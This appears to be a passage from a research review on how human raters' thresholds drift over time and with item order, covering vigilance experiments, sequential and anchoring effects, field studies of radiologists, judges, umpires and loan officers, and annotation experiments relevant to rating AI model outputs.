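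David Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many of these losses could be artefacts, because observers in modern vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 90% to 80% between the first and second halves of a session, with no false alarms in either. A higher threshold should lower both rates, but the false-alarm rate is already zero. Since d′ = z(H) − z(F), and z(H) drops from 1.28 to 0.84 while z(F) stays the same after the usual correction for a rate of zero, the calculated d′ falls by 0.44 even if only the threshold has moved.

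To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. A second group also saw lures, which were names of animals without four legs. The lures were as frequent as the targets and produced more false alarms. When the calculation included all the answers, sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups. When it included only targets and lures, the threshold still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

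Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the theory and the methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older literature, in which d′ fell even on some tasks that produced many false alarms. The artefact makes the average of 0.71 hard to trust, but one experiment with animal names cannot show that the true figure is zero.

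### What each change does to the curve

Hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to separate all the ways in which a tired observer can change. The alternative is to vary the strength of the items and plot the whole psychometric function. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a version that allows for lapses, moments when the observer guesses without having taken in the item. Written for a rater who approves or rejects responses, it is

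P(approve) = (1 − λ) · Φ((q − t)/s) + λ · g

As before, q is the quality of the response, t is the threshold and s is the random variation in the rater's impression. The lapse rate λ is the share of items on which attention fails, and g is the probability of guessing "approve" on those items. The table starts from t = 0, s = 1 and no lapses, and changes one parameter at a time.

| Change | Approval at q = −2.5 (very poor) | At q = 0 (borderline) | At q = 2.5 (excellent) | Trace in the curve |
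|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 99% | |
| Threshold rises by 0.5 | 0% | 31% | 98% | Moves sideways |
| Sensitivity halves (s = 2) | 11% | 50% | 89% | Becomes flatter |
| 10% lapses, every guess "reject" | 1% | 45% | 89% | Upper end drops |
| 10% lapses, half the guesses "approve" | 6% | 50% | 94% | Both ends move inwards |

Unlike a higher threshold, lapses affect even the clearest items. A project that checked its raters only with excellent reference items would miss the threshold shift almost entirely. It also could not distinguish halved sensitivity from lapses answered with "reject", since both reduce approval of those items to 89%.

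McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. They found that by the last block the threshold had risen, sensitivity had fallen and lapses had become more frequent.

Later experiments on the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, found evidence for shifts in threshold and lapses of attention, but not for a loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people watched pairs of small dots and reported when the gap between them was too wide. The pairs appeared in flickering visual noise at 40 a minute, a pace chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. Thresholds rose, lapses increased and people guessed "yes" less often, but the data gave decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The paper also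 reanalyzed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), including McCarley and Yamani, also attributed most of the decrement to thresholds and lapses. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* extends the result to a task where observers need two thresholds, one on each side of a midpoint.

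Most vigilance tasks ask for a response only when a target appears, so a missing response can mean either "no target" or inattention. Raters of model outputs have to label every item. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the same requirement, in which people judged whether each image in a stream had appeared for a short or a long time. One image in ten appeared for the long time. The criterion c rose by about 0.07 with each block of roughly five minutes, while sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. People also skipped more images as time went on, but these omissions did not account for the rise in c.

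### Why the threshold rises

Fatigue may explain only part of this movement. Another long-standing explanation is that observers start out overestimating how often targets will appear, and say "yes" less often as they learn how rare targets are. In 1978 A. Craig examined 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. It also fits a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun, who varied the share of targets between 2% and 36% and found that thresholds rose more over the session when targets were rarer.

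In the coloured-dot experiments, people without feedback shifted in the opposite direction. The results may differ because a skip of the pointer, like a target in visual search, is usually unmistakable once seen, so observers can learn that skips are rare without being told.

Learning the base rate cannot fully explain Mackworth's results, because his observers recovered after half an hour's rest and should not have forgotten in that time how rare the skips were. Lapses could explain the recovery, since rest may restore attention. If learning still explains most of the threshold shift, raters should drift less when they know roughly what share of their items deserves each label, and when neither label is rare.

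Gyles and colleagues came closest to these conditions, and their task also required some thought. On each trial, participants saw four three-digit numbers for 1.5 seconds and judged whether together they indicated normal or malicious network activity. Participants were told that the numbers averaged below 500 for normal activity and above 500 for malicious. Targets made up half of the practice trials and 20% of the main trials, and participants knew that targets would become less frequent.

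Among the 180 people in the analysis, the threshold did not move over 12 minutes. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but random error in judging the average of the numbers shrank slightly, and the overall share of "yes" answers barely changed. Gyles and colleagues suggest that people could hold their threshold steady because they could remember the number 500 exactly, unlike the brightness of a flash. A written rating guide might help in the same way if its standards were equally exact, but standards for helpfulness rarely are. Twelve minutes is also short compared with a typical rating shift.

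### Assimilation and contrast

Even a rested rater's judgements depend on the items that came just before. Psychologists have studied this mainly through absolute judgement, in which people give each item a number or category without a comparison item. Judgements can move towards the preceding items, which is called assimilation, or away from them, which is called contrast.

*Sequential biases on subjective judgments* describes a classic 1968 experiment in which M. K. Holland and G. R. Lockhead had people judge the loudness of sounds. People judged a sound as louder when the one just before it was loud (assimilation), but as quieter when the sounds two to five places back were loud (contrast). Lawrence Ward later found both effects in four experiments that used different methods of judgement. In ratings of sweetness, a higher rating on one trial led to a higher rating on the next.

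Assimilation also appears when the item never changes. *Showup identification decisions for multiple perpetrator crimes* (2018) describes an experiment by Howarth and Bulmer in which people sat in a dark room and, each time a bell rang, reported whether they saw a flash. The flash always had the same intensity, and people detected it half the time, but they tended to repeat their previous answer. A randomly drifting threshold could also produce such runs, as it did in the simulations by Vloeberghs and colleagues.

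The direction of the effect seems to depend largely on whether it comes from the earlier answer or the earlier item. People are drawn towards their previous answers and pushed away from the previous items. *Serial dependence in time perception requires consistent motor responses* (2026) cites an experiment by David Pascucci and colleagues in which people withheld their responses on some trials, and the attraction to earlier items gave way to repulsion. But other studies of faces and tilted lines found attraction even when people had given no earlier response. In *The impact of task measurements on sequential dependence* (2024), people judging how long stimuli lasted were drawn towards both their previous answers and the previous durations.

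How people approach the task also matters. *Sequential effects in preference decision* (2017) found assimilation when people stated how much they liked items shown one after another, probably because they had no need to compare each item with the last. Contrast tends to occur when people deliberately compare items or attend to their differences rather than their similarities. A rater who scores answers one at a time might therefore show assimilation, while one who thinks "this is worse than the last one" might show contrast. The experiment used no text, so this remains a guess.

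### Criterion-setting theory

Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams proposed a mechanism in 1984 that can produce effects in both directions. In their criterion-setting theory, an observer starts with a threshold based on general expectations about the task, and each trial makes small, temporary adjustments to it. The threshold at any moment is the starting value plus whatever remains of these adjustments.

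One process, tracking, depends on the observer's previous answers. Objects tend to persist, so something seen a moment ago is probably still there. Tracking therefore lowers the threshold after a "yes" and makes another "yes" more likely, which produces assimilation. A second process, stabilisation, depends on the strength of the items. It moves the threshold towards their recent average, where it best separates the current run of items. A strong item raises the threshold and makes a "yes" to the next item less likely, which produces contrast.

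If the tracking adjustment is larger at first but fades sooner, the theory reproduces the pattern Holland and Lockhead found. The figures below, invented for illustration, show the threshold after one strong item that received a "yes", ignoring the effects of later items.

| Items since the strong one | Tracking | Stabilisation | Net change in threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | Assimilation |
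| 2 | −0.10 | +0.16 | +0.06 | Contrast |
| 3 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 | Contrast |
| 4 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 | Contrast |
| 5 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.04 | Contrast |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

These adjustments are short-lived. In a randomly ordered queue, strong and weak items push the threshold in opposite directions, so the adjustments mostly add noise. A lasting shift requires a long run of similar items, such as an hour of answers from one weak model.

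### Range-frequency theory

Range-frequency theory, the rival explanation for the coloured-dot results, concerns the whole set of items a person has in mind instead of the last few. Allen Parducci, who set it out in 1965, expressed the judgement J as a weighted average:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R, the range value, is the item's position between the lowest and highest items, on a scale from 0 to 1. F, the frequency value, is the share of the set that the item outranks. The weight w determines how much each counts, and estimates of it are often near 0.5.

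Take an answer with a quality of 60 in a set that runs from 0 to 100, so that R is 0.6. If most of the other answers are poor and it outranks 80% of them, then with w = 0.5

J = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

If most of the others are good and the answer outranks only 40% of them, J falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. On a scale that divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts, the same answer gets a 4 in the first set and a 3 in the second. A rater who approves everything judged at 0.6 or above would approve it in the first set and reject it in the second. With w = 1, the judgement would be 0.6 in both sets, because only the extremes would count.

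The formula always predicts contrast, because surrounding an item with better ones lowers its frequency value. It cannot explain why people assimilate their rating of an item to the one just before it, and it doesn't specify which items belong to the set. For a rater, the set might be this morning's queue or every answer the rater has ever read. The shift in ratings lasts as long as the set stays the same. Shuffling a queue evens out short runs, but it doesn't remove the shift that occurs when most answers in the queue are good.

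### Anchoring

An earlier value can influence a judgment even when it comes from a different kind of item. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. The plainly arbitrary number moved the median by 20 points, over a third of the distance between the two anchors. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

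Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued in 2001 that people do this mainly with anchors they generate themselves. An American who is asked when George Washington became president may think of 1776, know that it is too early, and count forward until a year seems plausible. When someone else supplies the number, people more often consider whether it could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Consistent with this, Epley and Gilovich found in 2005 that payment and warnings reduced the effect of self-generated anchors but not of supplied ones. But Joseph Simmons and colleagues showed in 2010 that payment also reduces the effect of supplied anchors when people are sure in which direction to adjust.

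A third explanation comes closer to threshold drift. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor can change how people use the response scale while their impression of what they are rating stays the same. On this view, a rater who has just seen a score of 9 might give an average answer a 7 instead of a 6 without thinking any better of it. The basic experiment cannot distinguish this from a changed impression.

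The basic anchoring effect has replicated unusually well. In 2014 the Many Labs project put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects were large, and larger than in the original study. Effects from anchors that people merely happen to see have replicated less well. Clayton Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant named Studio 97 than at one named Studio 17, but David Shanks and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind in larger experiments in 2020. A score that a model suggests to an annotator resembles the Many Labs anchors, because the annotator has to accept or change it, while an unrelated number elsewhere on the screen resembles the restaurant names.

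### From flashes and tones to long texts

These experiments work because the items are brief, numerous and easy to order from weak to strong. Participants in the experiment by Gyles and colleagues made 480 judgements in 12 minutes, whereas a rater who spends three minutes on each answer makes 20 in an hour. At that pace it matters a great deal whether a threshold moves with the number of judgements or with the hours worked, and the vigilance experiments do not show which. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and declines over an hour are even the same phenomenon.

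Lapses also take a different form in reading, because a reader whose mind wanders can go back to the start of the paragraph, while someone who misses a flash cannot see it again. A tired reader may instead skim, and miss a false claim in the middle of an answer while still noticing its tone and layout. Such a rater would lose sensitivity to false claims but keep it for faults in tone and layout, which a single d′ cannot describe. Researchers also have no agreed scale of quality on which to plot the curve for answers that are well written but wrong.

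When a rater compares two responses, it is unclear whether the preceding item in a sequential effect is the other response in the pair or the last pair the rater judged. Raters spend several minutes and read hundreds of words between one judgement and the next, and none of the experiments described here tested whether the small adjustments in Treisman and Williams's theory persist across that gap.

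Pairwise comparison might protect raters from some of the decline, because both responses stay on the screen and raters don't have to rely on a remembered standard. Parasuraman's listeners kept their sensitivity when the task did not require them to remember a standard. But his sounds lasted a fraction of a second, whereas a rater with two long answers usually finishes reading one before starting the other, and has to compare the second with a memory of the first.

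## Field studies of radiologists, examiners and judges

Radiologists, exam markers and judges have more training and more at stake than most participants in the laboratory experiments. Like annotators, they work through long queues of complicated items, often at their own pace. Their thresholds also shift, but the best-documented shifts are far smaller than the one in the most famous study, of parole hearings in Israel.

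### Mammography

In English breast screening, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order and their vigilance declines as they go, they will be least vigilant for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested having the second reader go through the batch in the opposite order. Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1.19 million women, to be read in the same order or opposite orders.

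Having readers work in opposite orders made no clear difference to cancer detection. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same one (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points). In a post hoc analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the share of women whom a single reader recalled fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th woman, while the share in whom that reader detected cancer hardly changed. Reversing the order may have failed because readers differ in their thresholds and in the abnormalities they notice, so the extra women they recall early in a batch are not necessarily the same ones.

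Many readers start a new batch as soon as they finish one, so the same team later followed them across batches. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 360 readers and 1.07 million women from the trial, counting how many women a reader had examined since the reader's last break of at least 20 minutes. The table gives their fitted values, adjusted for the women's age and whether they had attended screening before.

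| Position since last break | Women recalled | Cancer detected | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.66% | 0.71% | 74 seconds |
| 20th | 4.24% | 0.70% | 64 seconds |
| 40th | 3.99% | 0.70% | 64 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 0.68% | 61 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 0.64% | 55 seconds |

Nearly all of the fall in recalls came from fewer false alarms. Neither the decline in detected cancers nor the change in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here has its medical meaning, the share of cancers detected, so it is a hit rate rather than d′. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers became more accurate the longer they worked.

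A higher threshold alone would produce almost the same figures. About 1% of the women had cancer, including those whose cancer was found within three years of screening. So at the start of a session, readers recalled roughly 70% of the women with cancer and 4.0% of those without, which gives a d′ of 2.28 and a c of 0.61. By the 200th woman, the false-alarm rate had fallen to 2.6%. If d′ had stayed the same, c would have risen to 0.80 and readers would have recalled 63% of the women with cancer, detecting cancer in 0.64% of all women, the same figure as in the table.

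This match doesn't prove that d′ stayed the same. The confidence interval for the change in detected cancers runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%, and the estimate becomes a small rise if any ten-minute pause counts as a break. The readers may have become better at telling the images apart, or only more reluctant to recall. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour an explanation in which the threshold rises, readers stop searching sooner and d′ stays constant.

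A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, discussed in the 2024 paper, found that over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5%. In the English data, the fitted rates fall by 24% and 5% over the same number of cases. These estimates are very similar, but the two studies are usually contrasted because only the Norwegian one found a statistically significant loss of detected cancers.

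This could be drift or learning. All the images in a batch come from one machine on one day, so the first few may help a reader get used to them. Reading time drops by about nine seconds over the first 20 women, which looks like warming up. But these readers examine at least 5,000 women a year and should already know how rare cancer is. Breaks also reset the recall rate only partly. It starts at about 5% after at least eight hours away and at 4.7% when the analysis includes sessions after shorter breaks. A quick warm-up followed by a slow rise in the threshold would fit these findings.

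The recall rate fell whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so the order of the women does not explain the pattern. The fall also agrees with the vigilance experiments, in which thresholds usually rose when targets were rare. If annotators behave like these readers, they would flag fewer harmful answers late in a session. This is most plausible for queues in which harmful answers are rare.

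### Exam marking

Examination boards watch for drift because a pupil's grade should not depend on the day someone marks the paper. They slip in papers with an agreed score, have two people mark the same paper, or ask markers to score early papers again at the end. Comparing markers only with one another reveals less, because their relative severity stays the same if everyone becomes two marks stricter during the week.

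In 2000 Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen reported on 16 markers who scored the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. Two markers scored each piece, and the markers rescored the first day's work at the end. Ten of the 16 differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last. An average over the whole week would therefore have misstated how severe many of them were on particular days.

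In 2011, George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird reported more mixed results from England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant overall trend towards severity or leniency, but individual markers' severity was significantly unstable over time. Both studies suggest that markers drift in different directions, whereas the mammogram readers showed a shared trend. Averaging several markers' scores can cancel some of the individual drift, but not a shared trend.

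Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, list other settings where researchers have detected drift, including Advanced Placement essays (which American pupils write for college credit), music assessment and tests of clinical skills. They worry less about large marking operations than about short competitions. Full-time markers of essays for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, read so many that they develop an accurate sense of the range. Giving these markers occasional calibration essays, and feedback when they deviate, works well.

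In a short competition, judges have to score the first performers before they know the field. A judge who knows only the performances so far should expect the best of the first two to beat about 67% of a large field, and the best of the first 20 to beat about 95%. If the judge advances only performers expected to beat at least 80% of the field, nobody can advance before the fourth performer.

This caution would lower the scores of good early performers but raise those of poor ones, so it cannot by itself explain why later performers do better on average. Wang and Pananjady cite research on figure skating in which each later place in the order raises a skater's percentile by an average of 2%. New annotators may face a similar problem with their first answers, though worked examples can show them the range in advance.

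### Decisions that reverse the one before

The shifts described so far build up over dozens of items or several days, but a threshold can also move after a single decision. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were all more likely to decide one way if their previous decision had gone the other way. Statisticians call this negative autocorrelation.

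The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 American immigration judges, who granted 29% of the applications. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge normally takes them in the order of filing. Across the full sample, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. But many judges grant or refuse nearly every application from certain countries, so the previous case can have little effect on those decisions. Without these judges, the difference was 1.1 points. It rose to 3.3 points when the two cases also fell on the same day and were of the same type, either both begun by the applicants or both begun by the government. The effect was smaller among experienced judges.

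Unlike the asylum records, the loan data show which decisions were correct. They came from an experiment in India in which bank employees, with an average of ten years' experience, assessed real applications whose outcomes the experimenters knew. Each session contained six files in random order. When loan officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a file after approving the previous one than after rejecting it. For officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points, which shrank to about 5 points under pay schemes that rewarded accuracy.

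Chen, Moskowitz and Shue convert such differences into the share of decisions that the sequence changes. If a person approves a share a of all files and is β less likely to approve after an approval, that share is

2βa(1 − a)

The formula adds the approvals lost after an approval to those gained after a rejection. Under the flat pay scheme, the total is 2.6% of decisions for all loan officers and 9% for the moderate ones.

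Random ordering did not make successive loans in the experiment independent, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. The chance that the next loan was good was 60% after a good loan and 80% after a bad one, so an officer who noticed this had reason to alternate between approving and rejecting. But officers approved good loans only 16 percentage points more often than bad ones, so the fixed mix by itself accounts for only about half a point of the 8-point difference. The researchers also found a similar effect after controlling for the true quality of each loan. Officers alternated less when accuracy paid better, whereas they should have alternated more if they had worked out the pattern.

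Baseball provides the clearest measure of quality, because cameras record where each pitch crossed. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. In about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, even for pitches in the same place. After calling strikes on two consecutive pitches, they were 2.1 points less likely to call a strike than after calling two balls. The effect was 10 to 15 times as large for pitches near the edge of the zone as for obvious ones, as expected if the threshold had moved slightly. The umpires' exact written standard did not prevent the shift, though it may have kept it small.

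Chen, Moskowitz and Shue prefer to explain the pattern by the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is unlikely to continue. A judge who has just granted asylum would expect the next case to be weaker before reading it. Contrast could produce the same decisions if the next case looked weaker beside a strong previous one. In the asylum and loan data, the previous decision mattered but the measured quality of the previous case did not, which favours the gambler's fallacy. But quality is hard to measure, and the researchers do not rule out contrast.

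Either way, the pattern differs from the laboratory finding that people tend to repeat their previous answer, and the reason is unclear. The field results suggest that raters working through a queue of approve/reject labels would be slightly less likely to approve a borderline answer after an approval than after a rejection. In a shuffled queue, this too would mostly add noise.

### Parole hearings

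Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported a much larger effect. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges on requests from prisoners and parolees, mostly for parole. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and breaks for a morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

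Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions had drained the judges' mental resources, so they increasingly chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. The number of cases since the break predicted rulings better than the minutes elapsed, but the two were closely related, so this is weak evidence about which one matters. The study did not measure mental fatigue, and because every break included food, it could not separate the effect of rest from that of eating. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, also object that the original paper proposed this explanation without testing it.

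The main dispute is over the order of the cases. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order was effectively arbitrary because it depended on when the prisoners' attorneys arrived. Judges chose when to take a break but did not know the details of the next case. Neither the severity of the crime nor the time served varied in a way that could explain the recovery after breaks.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each session. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer won 15% of the time, and those with one won 35%. That order would produce a decline towards the end of a session even if the judges never changed. But replacing every represented prisoner with an unrepresented one would lower the success rate by only 20 points, so the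 order of cases cannot explain the whole fall from 65% to nearly zero. The original team replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for these factors.

Glöckner (2023) used a simulation to show how a rational judge could produce a decline of similar size. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who has six minutes left before lunch and can guess roughly how long the next case will take would start a short case but leave a long one until after the break. The last cases of a session would then be mostly rejections, and the postponed cases would raise the approval rate afterwards. This explanation requires judges to know something about the next case in advance, perhaps from the look of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say that a clerk supplied the details only once the prisoner had appeared.

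The size of the effect is a reason for caution. If the cases stayed equally strong, a drop from 65% to 5% would require the threshold to rise by about two standard deviations of the judges' impressions, more than ten times the rise estimated for mammogram readers over 200 women. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell University, called the finding too neat to be plausible and asked for a replication with other judges.

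In a later study, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Levav, Meier and Avnaim (2025) again found in Israeli data that judges denied parole more often the further they were from their last break. They report that early and late cases were largely comparable. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original study, so an independent replication from another court system would still be valuable. The direction of the effect is now better supported than its original size, and neither study establishes that fatigue caused it.

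### Random and arbitrary case order

The table compares how each design keeps changes in the cases apart from changes in the person judging them.

| Setting | What determined the order | Measure of true quality | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Screening list, read forwards or backwards at random | Biopsies and cancers found within three years | Recalls fell from 4.7% to 3.2% over 200 women |
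| Loans | Random order with a nearly fixed mix of good and bad files | Whether the bank had approved the loan and the borrower had repaid it | Approval 8 points less likely after an approval, under flat pay |
| Asylum | Random assignment to judges, then order of filing | None | Grant 0.5 to 3.3 points less likely after a grant |
| Baseball | Players' choices | Recorded location of the pitch | Strike call 0.9 points less likely after a strike call |
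| Parole | Attorneys' arrival, though critics dispute this | None | Favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero |

When case order is random, early and late cases have the same average quality, so a trend in decisions must come from the people making them. Random assignment to judges is a weaker safeguard. It stops judges from choosing their cases, but applicants fleeing the same conflict may still arrive together. In the asylum study, such clusters would make consecutive decisions more alike, which would hide a tendency to alternate between grants and denials rather than create one. The parole study has no comparable protection. If weaker cases came last, approvals would fall just as they would if the judges' threshold rose.

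When cases do not arrive in random order, researchers need a good measure of each case's quality. Pitchers choose where to throw, but cameras recorded each pitch's location, so the researchers could compare umpires' calls on pitches in the same place. Such a measure helps even when the order is random, because researchers could not have told from the fall in recalls alone whether the mammogram readers were avoiding false alarms or missing cancers.

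Differences between people can also create false patterns. In New York, two immigration judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases and three others in more than 80%. If researchers pool such judges, grants tend to follow grants because both came from a lenient judge. Subtracting each person's average removes this pattern but creates a slight opposite one, because the average includes the decision under study. With six decisions per person, this alone produces a correlation of about −0.2 between any two of them. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue therefore excluded the current decision from a judge's average and the current session from a loan officer's.

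Randomizing the order also doesn't control for who is still working late in a session. Mammogram readers decide when to stop, so only those who kept going reach the 150th position, and they might have had lower recall rates from the start. To check for this, the 2024 analysis repeated the comparison among sessions of at least a given length, and the decline remained. Annotation logs have the same problem wherever raters can stop when they like.

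## Experiments and work logs from data annotation

Companies pay people to judge whether a web page answers a search, a translation is faithful or a tweet is hateful. Researchers have run experiments on this kind of labelling, and Microsoft has published an analysis of its work logs. Labels shift with the order of the questions, the quality of the preceding items and the time of day, and an AI system's suggestions can change them too. Most of these shifts are small compared with the lasting differences between raters.

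### Question order in hate-speech labelling

In 2022 Jacob Beck and colleagues had annotators decide, on separate screens, whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, report that annotators flagged 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share flagged as offensive was lower when that question came first (33.8%) than when it came second (35.4%).

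Kern and colleagues then ran a larger comparison with 3,000 tweets and 917 annotators in the United States. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Three annotators labelled each tweet under each layout, so differences between the layouts cannot come from the tweets.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
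| For each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Switching the order of the two questions within a tweet changed the share labeled hate speech by only 1.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the earlier difference. The order mattered more when annotators answered one question for up to 50 tweets before answering the other for the same tweets. They flagged 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they answered that question in the first round and 54.4% when they answered it in the second.

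Kern and colleagues suspect that annotators were tired by the second round. But the annotators had also read each tweet before, and an insult may shock less on a second reading. Either could raise the threshold for flagging. Tired annotators might also have become worse at telling offensive tweets from inoffensive ones, but there is no agreed list of offensive tweets to check that against.

The layout had a modest effect on models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, on each of the five sets and tested it on labels from all of them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on flagged tweets and its accuracy on unflagged ones. For offensive language it ranged from 77.2% with the one-screen labels to 80.2% with the best alternative, and for hate speech from 68.1% to 70.4%. A model did no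 better on labels from its own layout than on labels from the others, so models trained on different layouts probably did not learn sharply different criteria for what is offensive.

The order of the items can matter as well as the order of the questions. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Jacob Beck and colleagues that found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language. One of the Estonian annotators noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they felt more alert to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is a contrast effect, though the evidence is one annotator's impression rather than a measurement.

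### One preceding document or twenty

The best experiments on how preceding items affect ratings come from search engines, whose developers need labels for how well a document answers a query. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2013 experiment in which Falk Scholer and colleagues controlled the quality of the first 20 documents that judges saw on a topic. Judges who began with high-quality documents gave lower labels to the next 28 than judges who began with low-quality ones. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to moving three documents in ten by a whole grade.

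Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, found mostly the opposite. They took 400 queries from Bing and chose a target document for each. One group of 81 professional judges rated only the targets, as Bad, Good or Perfect. Two other groups rated another document for the same query before rating the target. Three judges from each group rated each target, and the majority rating became its label.

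Judges who had just rated a document Good were more likely to rate the target Good than judges who saw the target alone. They were also more likely to rate it Perfect after a Perfect document, and both results are examples of assimilation. After a Bad document, however, they were less likely to rate the target Bad, which is a contrast effect. The statistical evidence was much stronger for Good documents (chi-squared of 80) than for Bad (9) or Perfect (7) ones.

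Different people made the paired and the isolated judgements, so part of the result may have another explanation. Judges in the paired groups leaned towards Good after both Good and Bad documents. If they used that label more freely in general than the 81 judges who made the isolated judgements, that would explain both findings without any influence from the preceding document, though not the extra Perfect labels after Perfect documents.

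Shokouhi and colleagues also looked for the effect among ordinary searchers, using six weeks of Bing logs. They treated visits of 15 seconds or less as a sign of disappointment and visits of 30 seconds or more as a sign of satisfaction, and left out those in between. Their figures imply that searchers quickly left the second page they opened 44% of the time if the first had disappointed them, and 18% of the time if it had satisfied them.

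A poor list of results could lead someone to two disappointing pages, so Shokouhi and colleagues compared visits to the same page, for the same query, with and without an earlier click. The time spent on the page still differed. They acknowledge that some searchers read faster than others, which this comparison does not control for.

### Sequence effects in text annotation

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, searched for the influence of the previous label in existing datasets. Their basic model is

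labelₜ = β₀ + β₁ · labelₜ₋₁ + β₂ · qualityₜ + noise

where quality is an expert's label for the item or, for translations, the average score from at least 15 workers. If the previous label has no influence, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ indicates assimilation. A negative one indicates either contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

Two of the datasets came from yes/no tasks, in which workers judged whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events had happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. With a β₁ of −0.57, an item with an even chance of a "yes" after a "no" would have a 36% chance after a "yes". By comparison, asylum judges and baseball umpires were about one percentage point less likely to repeat a decision.

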